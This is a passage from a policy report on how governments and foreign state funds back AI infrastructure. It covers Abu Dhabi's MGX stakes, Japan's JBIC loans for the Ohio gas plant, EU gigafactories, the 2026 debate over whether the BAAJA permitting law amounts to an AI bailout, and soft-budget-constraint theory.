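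The value of the stake would not by itself justify a large rescue. If the lab in the earlier example needed $200 billion to avoid failure, the government's 5% would be worth only $50 billion even if the rescue restored the lab's full $1 trillion value. As an investor, the government would do better to let the company fail, unless it received many more shares for its money.

Political pressure could still push the government toward a rescue. Households that had come to expect yearly payments might demand that Congress protect them, and officials who had promoted the fund would not want it to collapse. Lenders might notice this pressure and charge the company less interest, which would turn the stake into an implicit guarantee even if nobody had intended one. The effect would probably be stronger under Sanders's plan because its payments would be much larger.

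The "no bailout" clause in Sanders's bill would bar the commission from using the fund's money to save a failing AI company, but Congress could still pay for a rescue from the general budget.

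## AI infrastructure paid for by foreign governments and state-owned funds

Foreign governments already put public money into American AI. Abu Dhabi's investment firm MGX holds shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Japan's state lenders have begun to finance a $33.3 billion gas plant in Ohio, beside a data center campus that OpenAI has leased. The European Union, by contrast, plans to share the cost of large computing centers, called AI gigafactories, on its own territory.

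| | Abu Dhabi (MGX) | Japan | EU gigafactories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | $49 billion first fund | $550 billion, with about $130 billion assigned to projects | About €30 billion for seven centers |
| Committed so far | Stakes in 14 companies, total not public | $11 billion of loans by September 2026 | Unclear |
| Legal form | Shares | Loans and loan insurance | Investment alongside companies |
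| Who loses first | MGX and other shareholders | Mostly the Japanese state | Probably the public share |
| What the state gets | Part of any growth in value | Repayment, a small share of later profits, lower US tariffs | Computing for European users |

### Abu Dhabi's shares in American labs

Abu Dhabi set up MGX with the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. MGX also invests money from outside Abu Dhabi. Its $49 billion fund drew investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026). They include pension funds and other sovereign wealth funds, according to Bu Shuqing of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, who was relaying a Bloomberg report. These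 outside investors would share any losses, but MGX has not published how much of the fund is Abu Dhabi's own money.

OpenAI named MGX in January 2025 as one of four initial shareholders in Stargate, along with SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI itself. The partners have not published the size or terms of MGX's stake. They also finance sites separately, so it is unclear which data centers the stake covers. For example, OpenAI (2026) describes its partnership with SB Energy, the SoftBank company building the Ohio campus, as part of Stargate. But Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) names SoftBank, OpenAI and Nvidia as investors in SB Energy and does not mention MGX.

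More is known about MGX's shares in the labs. Varghese (2026) reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round and joined a $20 billion round at xAI. It also co-led a round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, joined another at $965 billion, and bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November 2026. At the closing price on November 19, MGX had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic. The funding round totals combine money from many investors, so they don't show how much MGX contributed.

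If a lab failed, MGX, like any shareholder, would lose its money before the lenders lost any of theirs. MGX and its partners have also invested directly in data centers by buying the developer Aligned Data Centers and committing another $5 billion to expand it.

Abu Dhabi is both an investor in OpenAI and a customer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that Altman signed four agreements there in November 2026, covering uses from government permits to Mubadala's investment work. OpenAI and G42 had already announced a one-gigawatt Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025. Cheap energy and available capital are ordinary business reasons to build there, so the campus may not be a reward for the investment.

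### Japan's loans for American power plants

Japan promised in 2025 to invest up to $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Most of the financing comes through two state bodies. The Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) lends money, and Nippon Export and Investment Insurance (NEXI) insures loans from commercial banks. The Japanese government owns all of JBIC, and parliament approves its budget (Amano 2026, *Introduction of JBIC’s Financial Support for Investment in the EU*).

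The loans pass through companies that JBIC sets up in the United States. For the Ohio plant, JBIC put equity into a company called Japan Invest 3, which then borrowed $1.885 billion as a first installment. About $630 million came from JBIC and the rest from private lenders insured by NEXI, according to JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026). Japan Invest 3 invests the money in the power project.

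If the project fails, JBIC loses on its equity and its loan, and NEXI compensates the banks. The Japanese state would therefore bear most of the loss, although JBIC has not said what percentage of the bank loans NEXI covers. The arrangement for a gas plant in Pennsylvania is similar, except that the private lenders are the Tokyo branches of two American banks, Citibank and JPMorgan Chase. According to JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in Pennsylvania, United States* (2026), they provided about $1.6 billion of a $2.4 billion package with NEXI insurance, which exposes Japanese taxpayers to losses on the banks' loans.

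Japan has committed only a small part of the $550 billion. By the end of September 2026, JBIC and the banks had approved $10.97 billion of loans for five projects, including $3.66 billion from JBIC, according to a finance ministry document reported by Akinai Kanehiro (2026) of the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. That is 2% of that total, or about 8% of the expected cost of the seven projects announced so far. The Ohio plant received $5.9 billion and the Pennsylvania plant $2.4 billion. JBIC expects both to supply data centers, so at least three-quarters of the approved lending supports AI indirectly. The share could grow, since Japan's trade minister expects AI and chips to feature heavily in the next round, according to *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* (Stan, 2026).

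JBIC included about ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) for the American program in its plan for the next fiscal year and asked the government for ¥378 billion of new capital to support its lending. In October 2026, officials at Japan's finance ministry replied that loans were not progressing as expected, questioned the ¥10 trillion figure and asked for a better explanation of the request for new capital.

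Japanese law limits JBIC's lending to 11 times its capital, and that capital is about ¥3.7 trillion, or $24 billion. If JBIC lent $11.1 billion, a third of the Ohio plant's full cost, and lost half of that loan, the loss would use up 23% of its capital and lower its lending limit by about $60 billion. The government would then have to add capital or accept that JBIC could lend less.

### Who controls the projects, and who gets the cash

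The *Memorandum of Understanding* that Japan and the United States signed in September 2025 sets the terms for the projects Japan funds. The US president chooses projects from a list recommended by a committee that the commerce secretary chairs. Japan can comment beforehand through a joint consultation committee, in which the Japan Bank for International Cooperation takes part (JBIC, 2026). After the president chooses a project, Japan has at least 45 business days to provide the money. The United States sets up and runs a company for each project. Neither government owes the other a duty to protect its interests.

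Japan supplies the money, and the US government helps with land, permits and customers. The two split the project's available cash equally until each has received the amount Japan is due in repayment. After that, the United States gets 90% and Japan gets 10%.

Suppose Japan provides $10 billion for a power plant, with repayment over 20 years at 6% interest. In the first year Japan is due $0.5 billion of principal and $0.6 billion of interest, or $1.1 billion. Leaving taxes aside, the plant would have to produce twice that amount for Japan to be paid on time.

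| Plant's available cash in the first year | Japan gets | United States gets | Japan's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion | $0.75 billion | $0.35 billion |
| $2.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | none |
| $3.0 billion | $1.18 billion | $1.82 billion | none |

In its first year, the plant would need cash equal to 22% of its cost to pay Japan on time, which would be very high for a power plant. Any shortfall carries over to later years. If the plant produced a steady $1.5 billion a year, Japan would need about 28 years to recover its money with interest. After 20 years, the length of OpenAI's lease in Ohio, Japan would still be owed about $4.5 billion.

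Japan also can't charge much extra for a risky project, because the memorandum caps its interest margin at the average that JBIC and banks backed by NEXI have recently charged on long loans. Japan gets other benefits, including lower tariffs and a preference for Japanese suppliers where feasible. Some Japanese companies have expressed interest in supplying equipment for the Ohio and Pennsylvania plants. The memorandum gives Japan no right to use the computing power.

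Japan may refuse to fund a project, but it would then temporarily lose its claim to interest in the equal split, apparently including on projects it had already funded. In the example above, if the plant produced $2.2 billion, Japan's share would fall from $1.1 billion to $0.62 billion. The United States would keep the difference each year until the total matched the amount Japan had refused to provide.

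The president could also raise tariffs on Japanese goods. CSIS's *New Documents Reveal Next Steps for U.S.-Japan Trade Deal* calls this persistent leverage over Japan. In principle, Japanese law offers some protection, because it lets JBIC lend only when it is confident of repayment. The memorandum isn't legally binding and cannot override that law. But Japanese officials would have to weigh the risk of a doubtful loan against what new tariffs would cost Japanese exporters, so they might approve projects that an ordinary lender would reject.

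### The Ohio plant and OpenAI

The gas plant in Pike County, Ohio, is the clearest case of a foreign government financing infrastructure for a particular American AI lab. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* describes $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for 9.2 gigawatts of gas power. The plant will connect to the local grid and supply a 10-gigawatt data center campus on the same site. OpenAI has leased most of the campus for 20 years.

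Japan's money pays for the power plant but not the data centers. In its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, SB Energy told federal permitting officials that it did not expect federal financing for the data center complex either. Private investors and lenders will have to pay for the complex, with help from Nvidia's guarantees. According to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), these guarantees would cover SB Energy's loss on a sale of the site if OpenAI gave up the lease and no other tenant replaced it. The reported terms do not mention the power plant, so the guarantees may not cover Japan's loans.

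Japan approved its first loans before the plant had all its permits. On November 19, 2026, Ohio regulators were still considering the first 1.7 gigawatts, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026). Japan's risk depends largely on the contract for selling the plant's electricity, which the governments have not published. If the campus must pay for a minimum amount of power, as Southern Company's data center customers must, Japan will have some protection when OpenAI uses less than that. Otherwise, the plant will have to sell the unused power on the grid.

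### European computing centers

In February 2025, the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories so that scientists and smaller companies, not just the biggest firms, could train large models. Xinhua reported that by November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was describing a plan for seven gigafactories costing about €30 billion. It is unclear how much of that would be public money or how much governments have firmly committed.

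The Commission originally said that the EU budget would reduce the risk for other investors in the fund. This suggests that public money would take losses before private money, but the announcement did not give the exact order of losses. The final split could also differ between centers, since national governments and companies will help pay for them.

Campus AI, a venture in France, already combines public and private investors. The state investment bank Bpifrance, MGX and the French lab Mistral plan to use it to develop up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity. Mistral will get priority access, according to Varghese. Bpifrance could therefore lose money without the French government getting first use of the computers, though the project may still help France keep a leading lab.

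European governments are paying mainly for domestic computing, so they have little direct exposure to American labs' debts. They will still pay American chip companies. Stan notes that the EU's trade deal with Washington commits it to buying US chips.

### Buying computing compared with guaranteeing debt

A government that buys computing for its own use can still use it for research, health care or defense if the seller later struggles, and it usually decides what to run. When a government guarantees a company's debt instead, the company decides how to use the data center. Altman's suggestion that governments build and own computing capacity resembles a purchase, though an owner also bears the risk that its chips lose value.

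A government could agree to buy $2 billion of computing a year for five years from a new data center, or guarantee $8 billion of the data center's debt, as in the earlier example.

| What happens | Government buys computing | Government guarantees debt |
|---|---|---|
| The project goes as planned | Pays $10 billion and gets computing | Pays nothing |
| Computing prices fall 30% after one year | Pays $2.4 billion above market prices over the next four years, but still gets computing | Pays nothing unless the owner defaults |
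| The owner defaults and the site sells for half the debt | May lose service and any money paid in advance | Loses $4 billion |

The purchase costs more if all goes well, so it makes sense only if the government needs the computing. But as a buyer, the government would lose little from a pause in training, since it could keep using its capacity. If the labs needed fewer chips, computing might even be cheaper when the contract came up for renewal.

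Abu Dhabi is both a customer and a shareholder of OpenAI, so during a pause it could keep using the company's existing models but could lose billions on its investment.

### Who would lose if an American lab paused

Abu Dhabi would probably be the first affected by a pause, because the stock market would react within hours. MGX's Anthropic stake is worth the $20 billion gain plus the purchase price, so if a pause cut Anthropic's share price by 30%, MGX and its investors would lose more than $6 billion on paper. The price might fall much less if investors expected the pause to be short, or if every leading lab paused at once.

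MGX does not appear to have a board seat or a veto at Anthropic or OpenAI, but its full agreements with them are not public. Its influence would come mainly from the labs' need for more money. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds were discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion in November 2026. A lab hoping to raise that much would have to consider how those investors would react to a pause, even if they had no formal vote on it.

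Japan would lose nothing right away if OpenAI paused training but kept paying its bills. The first 800 megawatts of the Ohio campus will not open until 2028, so a six-month pause in 2027 would end before the campus needed any power. Japan would be at risk if a longer pause led OpenAI to break its lease or cancel later buildings, because the plant would then need other buyers for its power.

Japan's potential losses would also depend on when a pause came. By September 2026, Japan had approved only $5.9 billion of the Ohio plant's $33.3 billion, so it could avoid lending much of the rest if developers scaled the plant back early. It would have far more to lose if they had already built the whole plant.

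Under its agreement with Washington, Japan mainly chooses whether to fund the next project or installment. It can also end the memorandum with written notice, but the two governments would still have to discuss what to do with existing investments. The agreement gives Japan no say over OpenAI's training or model releases.

Lower power sales would also reduce the US government's income, because it gets at least half of the plant's available cash, despite having lent none of the construction money. Unlike Japan, the US government would control the company that owns the investment. This would give it a say over how the plant responded to a pause, but no direct control over OpenAI.

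Local governments in Ohio have a smaller interest. Under terms that Pike County (2026) published for comment, they would exempt each data center from property tax for 15 years in return for payments totaling up to $1.5 billion. SB Energy would owe $120 million of that even if no building operated. The rest would come from payments of about $5.4 million a year for each building it completed. Canceling five of the 17 planned buildings would cost the county, its schools and other local bodies about $406 million over 15 years. A short pause would at most delay the payments.

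The EU and its member states would lose the least from a pause at an American lab because their planned centers would serve European users, who could keep training their own models or running existing ones. The main exception would be a gigafactory that relied on an American lab as a large customer. Its public investors could also lose money, and any say they had over the lab's plans would depend on the center's contract.

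## The 2026 dispute over an AI bailout

By early December 2026 the US government had not guaranteed any AI lab's debt, but critics argued that a bailout had already begun. Some pointed to state funds that protect life insurance customers, because life insurers hold loans to data centers. Others objected to a federal law on construction permits that President Trump signed on December 3. A sharp fall in AI shares that autumn had made both arguments more urgent.

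### From a data center loan to state taxpayers

Private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money, have bought several large life insurers. Apollo acquired Athene in 2022, and KKR bought Global Atlantic a couple of years earlier, as Dayen explains in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (2026). Many of these firms also run private-credit businesses that lend to data centers. Public money could reach those loans in five steps:

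1. Customers buy life insurance and annuities, which pay a regular income in retirement. The insurer won't have to pay most of them for many years.
2. The insurer invests their money in private credit, including loans to data centers.
3. Some data centers default, and the losses exceed the insurer's capital.
4. State regulators take over the insurer, and a state guaranty fund protects its policyholders up to a limit.
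5. The fund collects the money from the surviving insurers, which can usually subtract it from their state taxes over time.

The last two steps come from *Private Credit's State Backstop*, by the legal scholars Granato and Drall (2026). Life insurers do not go through ordinary bankruptcy, and the guaranty funds raise most of their money only after an insurer fails. In most states, the surviving insurers eventually get full credit for their contributions against the tax on insurance premiums. State taxpayers therefore bear most of the cost in the end.

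Most states protect up to $250,000 of an annuity's value and $300,000 of a life insurance death benefit, though some protect more. Customers with larger policies must wait for a share of whatever the failed insurer's assets bring in. States also limit how much a fund can collect from each insurer in a year, commonly to 2% of its premiums, so paying for a big failure could take a long time.

Suppose an insurer has $50 billion of assets, including $10 billion of data center loans, and owes its policyholders $46 billion. The other $4 billion is its owner's capital. If 90% of any shortfall falls within the coverage limits, the losses divide as follows.

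| | Loans lose 50% | Loans lose 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $5 billion | $8 billion |
| Private equity owner | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Policyholders above the limits | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Other insurers, then mostly state taxpayers | $0.9 billion | $3.6 billion |

Dayen's warning that "the private equity firm won't have to pay; you will" is only partly right. The owner would lose its capital first, although it might already have earned a lot in fees. Once that capital is gone, the owner loses nothing more, however bad the loans turn out to be. The guaranty funds also create the same moral hazard as a loan guarantee, because customers have less reason to ask what the insurer does with their money, and a risky insurer can keep attracting it.

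The guaranty fund would pay retirees and families, but not the data center's owner or other lenders. So the public would absorb some of the losses on AI debt without keeping any AI company in business.

It is hard to tell how likely this is. In 2025, life insurers held $807 billion of private bonds that are hard to sell (Rosanes, 2026, *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators*), but that covers every kind of borrower. The American Prospect describes private credit as the main source of speculative AI financing. Hepp estimates all AI-related private credit at about $200 billion, less than half of what hyperscalers owe on their own bonds, and insurers hold only part of that private credit. The insurer in the example above has a fifth of its assets in data center loans, which would be an unusually large bet on one industry.

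Lucas (2026) reported in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* that in June 2026 the national association of state insurance regulators was examining whether credit ratings on data center debt were reliable. Insurers can hold less capital against highly rated debt, so if a rating is too generous, the insurer has too little capital to absorb a loss. Berry (2026) reported in *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?* that some insurers have also moved obligations to offshore reinsurers or to their own subsidiaries, which makes it harder for states to check that there is enough money to cover those obligations.

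### Emergency loans from the Federal Reserve

The federal government could act on a much larger scale. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932, lets the Fed lend to companies other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Fed did not use this power for about seven decades before the 2008 crisis. In 2020 it used it to buy corporate bonds, with money from Congress to cover the first losses. A similar program could buy hyperscalers' bonds or lend to the funds that finance data centers.

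Sarah Bloom Raskin, a former Fed governor and deputy Treasury secretary, thinks Trump could use this power to reward allies. In an October essay for The Atlantic, reprinted in *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA* (Raskin, 2026), she argues that the president would control rescue powers with almost no limits if the AI bubble burst. She expects troubled companies to ask Trump, the Treasury secretary or the Fed chair to declare an emergency, and she doubts the Supreme Court would stop them.

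In 2010 Congress barred the Fed from using Section 13(3) to save a single failing company or to lend to an insolvent one, and it required the Treasury secretary to approve each program. But the Fed considers a program broad enough if at least five companies could use it, and the AI industry has more than five large borrowers. Officials would also have some freedom to decide whether a company was insolvent or only short of cash. These limits would make it hard to rescue OpenAI alone, but they might not prevent a broader program for AI debt.

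### The autumn fall in AI shares

On November 5, 2026, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315. That left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Dayen had counted two drops of 10% or more by the end of July, so this was at least the index's third that year. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported that an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. On December 4 the Nasdaq closed at 24,187, slightly below its November 5 close.

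Problems with AI credit began before the November sell-off. Raskin notes that in September Oracle delayed paying debt on a data center by invoking force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a company from its obligations because of events beyond its control. In October, OpenAI cut its revenue forecasts significantly, and CoreWeave's shares plunged. Investors rushed to buy credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults.

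Oracle's delay is the most worrying of these for lenders because it affected a payment. A lower share price does not cause a default by itself, but it makes selling new shares more expensive, so a company that needs cash may have to borrow more just as lenders become nervous. That would be serious for CoreWeave and OpenAI, but much less so for Microsoft or Alphabet, which have large profits from other businesses.

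### What the permitting law does

Two weeks after the sell-off, the Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) by 62 votes to 33. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that fifteen Democrats voted for it and two Republicans voted against it. The House approved it at the start of December, with most Democrats opposed. Trump signed it on December 3, and the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) promised faster permits, lower costs and more jobs.

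The nearly 500-page bill covers energy, transport and industrial projects in general. Its main provisions would make them easier to approve and build:

- Federal agencies get less time for environmental reviews and must keep them narrower.
- Opponents of an energy project have 150 days to sue instead of five years, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026).
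- The government has less power to take back a permit it has already issued.
- Federal regulators get more authority to approve large power lines.

The law also directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. In *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy Grid Strategies estimates that data centers could contribute $55 billion to transmission costs, $35 billion more than under the old policy. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures supported the work. Edwards reports that the estimate covers a decade, so the extra cost would average $3.5 billion a year. Amazon alone spent over 20 times that on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, so the new charges would hardly slow construction.

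### The case for the law

Supporters say the law will lower electricity bills and help clean energy. Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026), from a climate advocacy group, notes that permits for a major power line can take up to 17 years, compared with less than three for a gas pipeline. The United States built only about 300 miles of high-voltage lines in 2024, while the group thinks the country needs about 5,000 a year. Data centers that can't get power from the grid often plan their own gas plants, and developers have proposed about 90 gigawatts of these. With more power lines, some of these data centers could use wind and solar from the grid instead.

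Evergreen Action also argues that the law protects households from paying for a data center that closes early or never opens. Southern Company's contracts only partly protect households from these costs. States may use the extra revenue from data centers to cut other customers' rates.

The law also has support from people who care more about speed than climate. ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026) emphasizes deadlines for reviews and protection from years of lawsuits. *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that business groups, many unions and both the fossil fuel and renewable energy industries backed the bill. The administration expects $1.5 trillion of new energy investment, but *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) notes that Trump and the bill's Democratic sponsors want different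 kinds of projects.

Critics dispute the savings. *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits* (Cha and Kircher, 2026), a memo to congressional staff by two university researchers, argues that the bill would speed up data center construction with little or no benefit for household budgets. Raskin and her co-author Kristina Karlsson add that higher grid charges give data centers a reason to leave the grid and burn gas on site. If many did, data centers would contribute less than the estimated $55 billion. The amendment that the Senate passed on the day of the signing could lower the total further by exempting some data centers.

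### Is a permitting law a bailout?

Climate writer Brad Johnson had already used the bailout label during the Senate debate, in *Turn Off the BAAJA AI-Bailout Bulldozer* (Johnson, 2026), where he argued that the bill would speed up data centers powered by fossil fuels. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) make the fullest argument for the label in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, which The Nation published between the Senate and House votes. They concede that the bill does not explicitly make taxpayers rescue AI companies.

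Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer rely on a distinction between overt and covert bailouts that the law professor Cheryl Block drew after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Overt bailouts give troubled companies cash, loan guarantees or similar support, while covert ones help them less visibly, through weaker regulation, tax relief or protection from competitors. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call BAAJA a covert bailout because it would give AI companies the energy policies they want and make it easier to keep building data centers despite the financial risks.

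They also see the law as part of a pattern. In August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted certain data center bonds from rules on packaging debt for sale to investors. In November the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had similarly argued a year earlier in *You may already be bailing out the AI business* that regulatory changes and public money already protected AI companies from a pullback by private investors.

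Raskin and Karlsson call BAAJA a "regulatory AI bailout" and compare it to two laws from the early 1980s that loosened the rules for savings and loan associations. Those lenders took bigger risks, and rescuing them cost taxpayers more than $120 billion. The comparison is imperfect because BAAJA makes data centers easier to build but does not insure their debt. The federal government already insured savings and loan deposits when those laws passed, so letting the lenders take more risk directly increased what taxpayers might owe.

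The bill's timing also counts against calling it a bailout. Its sponsors introduced it on September 30, according to U.S. Congress' *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), before the Nasdaq reached its October record. Geman describes it as the result of years of lobbying by many industries. Most of the bill's beneficiaries were not in financial trouble.

Even so, the law could help some AI lenders. An unfinished data center earns no rent until it gets power, so faster approval of its power line could prevent a default. Lenders also face less risk if a court or a later administration can't easily cancel a permit. But easier construction would add competing data centers, which would lower rents and the value of existing ones if demand fell. The law therefore helps creditors of unfinished projects more than creditors of data centers already running.

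The August exemption for data center bonds fits the idea of a covert bailout better than BAAJA does, because it applies specifically to AI-related debt and could help spread risky loans to more investors.

### The Open Markets case against a rescue

Matthew Scherer, who co-wrote the Nation article, also wrote a long report opposing a rescue for AI companies, published by the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that opposes corporate monopolies. Scherer finds that governments usually justify a bailout by saying either that the company is too important to lose, or that it deserves help because it is basically sound and got into trouble through no fault of its own.

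Scherer argues that neither justification for a bailout applies to AI. In his view, the industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, and technology companies do not spread financial panic the way banks do. He adds that AI companies would be responsible for their own trouble because they borrowed heavily before they had the revenue to repay. Scherer would use other policies to help people hurt by a crash, and warns that rescuing the companies would encourage more reckless borrowing and weaken trust in democratic institutions.

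The point about blame is persuasive. OpenAI's partners, for example, chose to borrow for a customer that was losing billions of dollars. The claim that AI is unimportant is much weaker, because it depends on treating most of the industry's promises as hype. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). The company still had an operating loss, but customers clearly find its models useful.

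Scherer's own figures also show why a crash would be hard to ignore. In March 2026 eight American technology companies were together worth $22 trillion and made up 36% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The whole US stock market was worth more than twice the country's annual output, and about 60% of Americans owned shares.

Several of the critical articles come from the same few people. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis, Scherer's co-author at The Nation, also co-wrote *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026). The Nation article links to Scherer's report to support calling BAAJA a covert bailout. These pieces should count as one line of argument, not separate confirmations. Raskin, the AI Now Institute, and Granato and Drall reached their conclusions separately.

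Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis argue mostly on political grounds. They say that Barack Obama's presidency suffered because voters thought it had saved bankers and abandoned everyone else, and that Democrats could win a lasting majority by refusing to rescue AI companies. This may be good advice for the party, but it does not show whether a rescue would help the economy.

### The case for a rescue

Few people openly advocate an AI bailout. The best arguments for one concern recession, which Sacks warned about in 2025, and national security.

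A crash could sharply reduce household spending. In Hepp's stress test, AI-linked shares lose at least $10 trillion. If people cut their spending by 3 cents for every dollar they lost, they would spend $300 billion less a year, or roughly 1% of US GDP. Spending on data centers would also fall. Covering the $60 billion to $140 billion that lenders lose in the same test looks fairly cheap compared with such a recession.

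However, repaying lenders would not bring back $10 trillion of share value or persuade companies to build data centers that nobody wanted to rent. Although a recession justifies supporting the economy, it is a poor reason to protect investors who lent to AI companies, because the government could use the same money for tax rebates or unemployment benefits, which would reach households directly.

The argument for a bailout is stronger if the danger is a panic among lenders. Hepp, writing for Chicago Booth, points out that an investor may own technology shares, infrastructure funds, private-credit funds and insurers' debt, and treat them as separate risks even though all depend on demand for AI. If nobody knew who had the losses, lenders might stop lending even to healthy businesses. Banks would be exposed too, because up to a quarter of their loans to other financial companies now go to private-credit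 firms, compared with 1% in 2013.

In that case the Fed could make short-term loans to solvent companies against good collateral. This is a central bank's traditional job, and Raskin accepts it as the original reason for rescues. The loans might stop a panic at little cost to the public. The difficulty is deciding what counts as good collateral. Microsoft's bonds probably qualify, but used GPUs might not.

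The national security argument is that the United States would fall behind China if its AI labs and data centers shut down. Bankruptcy usually would not destroy a data center, though, because a new owner could buy it cheaply and keep it running. The government could also block a foreign buyer it did not trust.

A bankrupt lab would be a harder case. Its researchers could leave, and it might cut spending on security just when competitors or foreign spies were most interested in stealing its models. The government would have a good reason to pay for security and keep essential services running until someone took over. It could do that without bailing out the shareholders or repaying every lender in full.

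Supporters and opponents therefore have less to disagree about than the word "bailout" suggests. A government can keep a useful data center open while the data center's lenders take losses. It is unclear whether a government could impose those losses in a crisis, when lenders would warn that the losses would spread and officials would have little time to check.

### Opposition from the right

Conservatives also oppose a rescue. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (Horowitz, 2026), a columnist for the conservative outlet Blaze Media compares the situation to the rescues of 2008 and 2009, which helped give rise to the Tea Party movement against government spending. He complains that Republicans are leading the way this time. He also argues that the government has grown too close to the industry, citing its involvement in the dispute over Jensen Huang's job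 at Nvidia.

Blaze Media had earlier objected to OpenAI's requests for aid in *When the AI bubble bursts, guess who pays*. The article compares the requests to China's system of state-backed companies, except that the Chinese government at least owns what it pays for. Warren raised a similar objection from the left.

The two sides agree less about tax breaks for data centers. The AI Now Institute, whose *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists federal actions against a rescue, wants to limit these tax breaks, while Michel of the Cato Institute defends some of them.

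Opposition from both parties would make it hard for Congress to vote for an AI bailout. Fed lending and payments by state guaranty funds could therefore become more important, since neither would require a new vote in Congress.

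## What governments did when guaranteed or state-owned projects ran into trouble

Governments with money in a struggling project have often kept it going, but they have sometimes imposed harsh terms or let it close. After the reactor builder Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017, the US government offered more loan guarantees for a half-built nuclear plant in Georgia, and the owners finished it. A similar plant in South Carolina had no federal guarantee, and its owners abandoned it. When the government rescued General Motors and Chrysler in 2009, it pushed them to close factories, removed GM's chief executive and made creditors take losses.

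### Why funders keep paying for bad projects

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that companies in socialist economies paid little attention to their losses because they expected the state to cover them. He called this a soft budget constraint. A company has a hard budget constraint if it must close when its money runs out.

Most explanations of soft budgets were political, such as that governments wanted to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that even a lender who cares only about profit can have the same problem because of sunk costs, money already spent that can't be recovered. Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, gives a simpler version with fast and slow projects. Developers know which kind they have, but the lender finds out only after making the first loan.

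Suppose any finished project is worth $7 billion to the lender. A fast project costs $5 billion, and a slow one needs a second $5 billion to finish.

1. Before lending anything, the lender would compare a slow project's full cost of $10 billion with its $7 billion value. It would lose $3 billion, so it would refuse if it could tell that the project was slow.
2. After spending the first $5 billion, the lender compares only the remaining $5 billion with the $7 billion value. Stopping would lose the whole $5 billion, while finishing reduces the total loss to $3 billion. So the lender pays.

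Developers with slow projects can predict that the lender will make a second loan, so they apply for the first. If 80% of applicants have fast projects, the lender still expects to make 0.8 × $2 billion − 0.2 × $3 billion = $1 billion per applicant, and it keeps lending. It would make $1.6 billion if it could commit to never making a second loan, because developers with slow projects would then stay away. But nobody would believe that promise, since breaking it saves the lender $2 billion each time.

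Dewatripont and Maskin found that having several smaller lenders can make the promise believable. If the first lender has no money left, the developer must find a second one, who will want a share of the project's value. The first lender then has less reason to supervise the work, and the second can't check how well the first supervised it. If poor supervision cut the expected value of the finished project from $7 billion to $4.5 billion, nobody would lend the second $5 billion.

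A national government is more like the single large lender, because it can usually raise more money. It may also count benefits that a bank would ignore. If it valued a project's jobs at $1 billion, it would spend the second $5 billion even if the project were worth only $4.5 billion.

Maskin also describes a model by the economist Ilya Segal in which a monopolist passes up a chance to cut its costs. The government wants the product enough to subsidize it, and the subsidy is worth more to the company than the profit it would earn by cutting costs. This strategy fails when there are enough competitors, because the government can let any one company close.

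These models explain why a funder might refinance a project that costs too much. They explain less about a safety pause, which could interrupt a profitable project to protect people who have no part in the deal. Their main lesson for such a pause is that the closer a project is to completion, the less its funder saves by stopping it. The models also assume, as Maskin acknowledges, that a funder can't earn a reputation for toughness, but some governments might.

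### Vogtle and V.C. Summer

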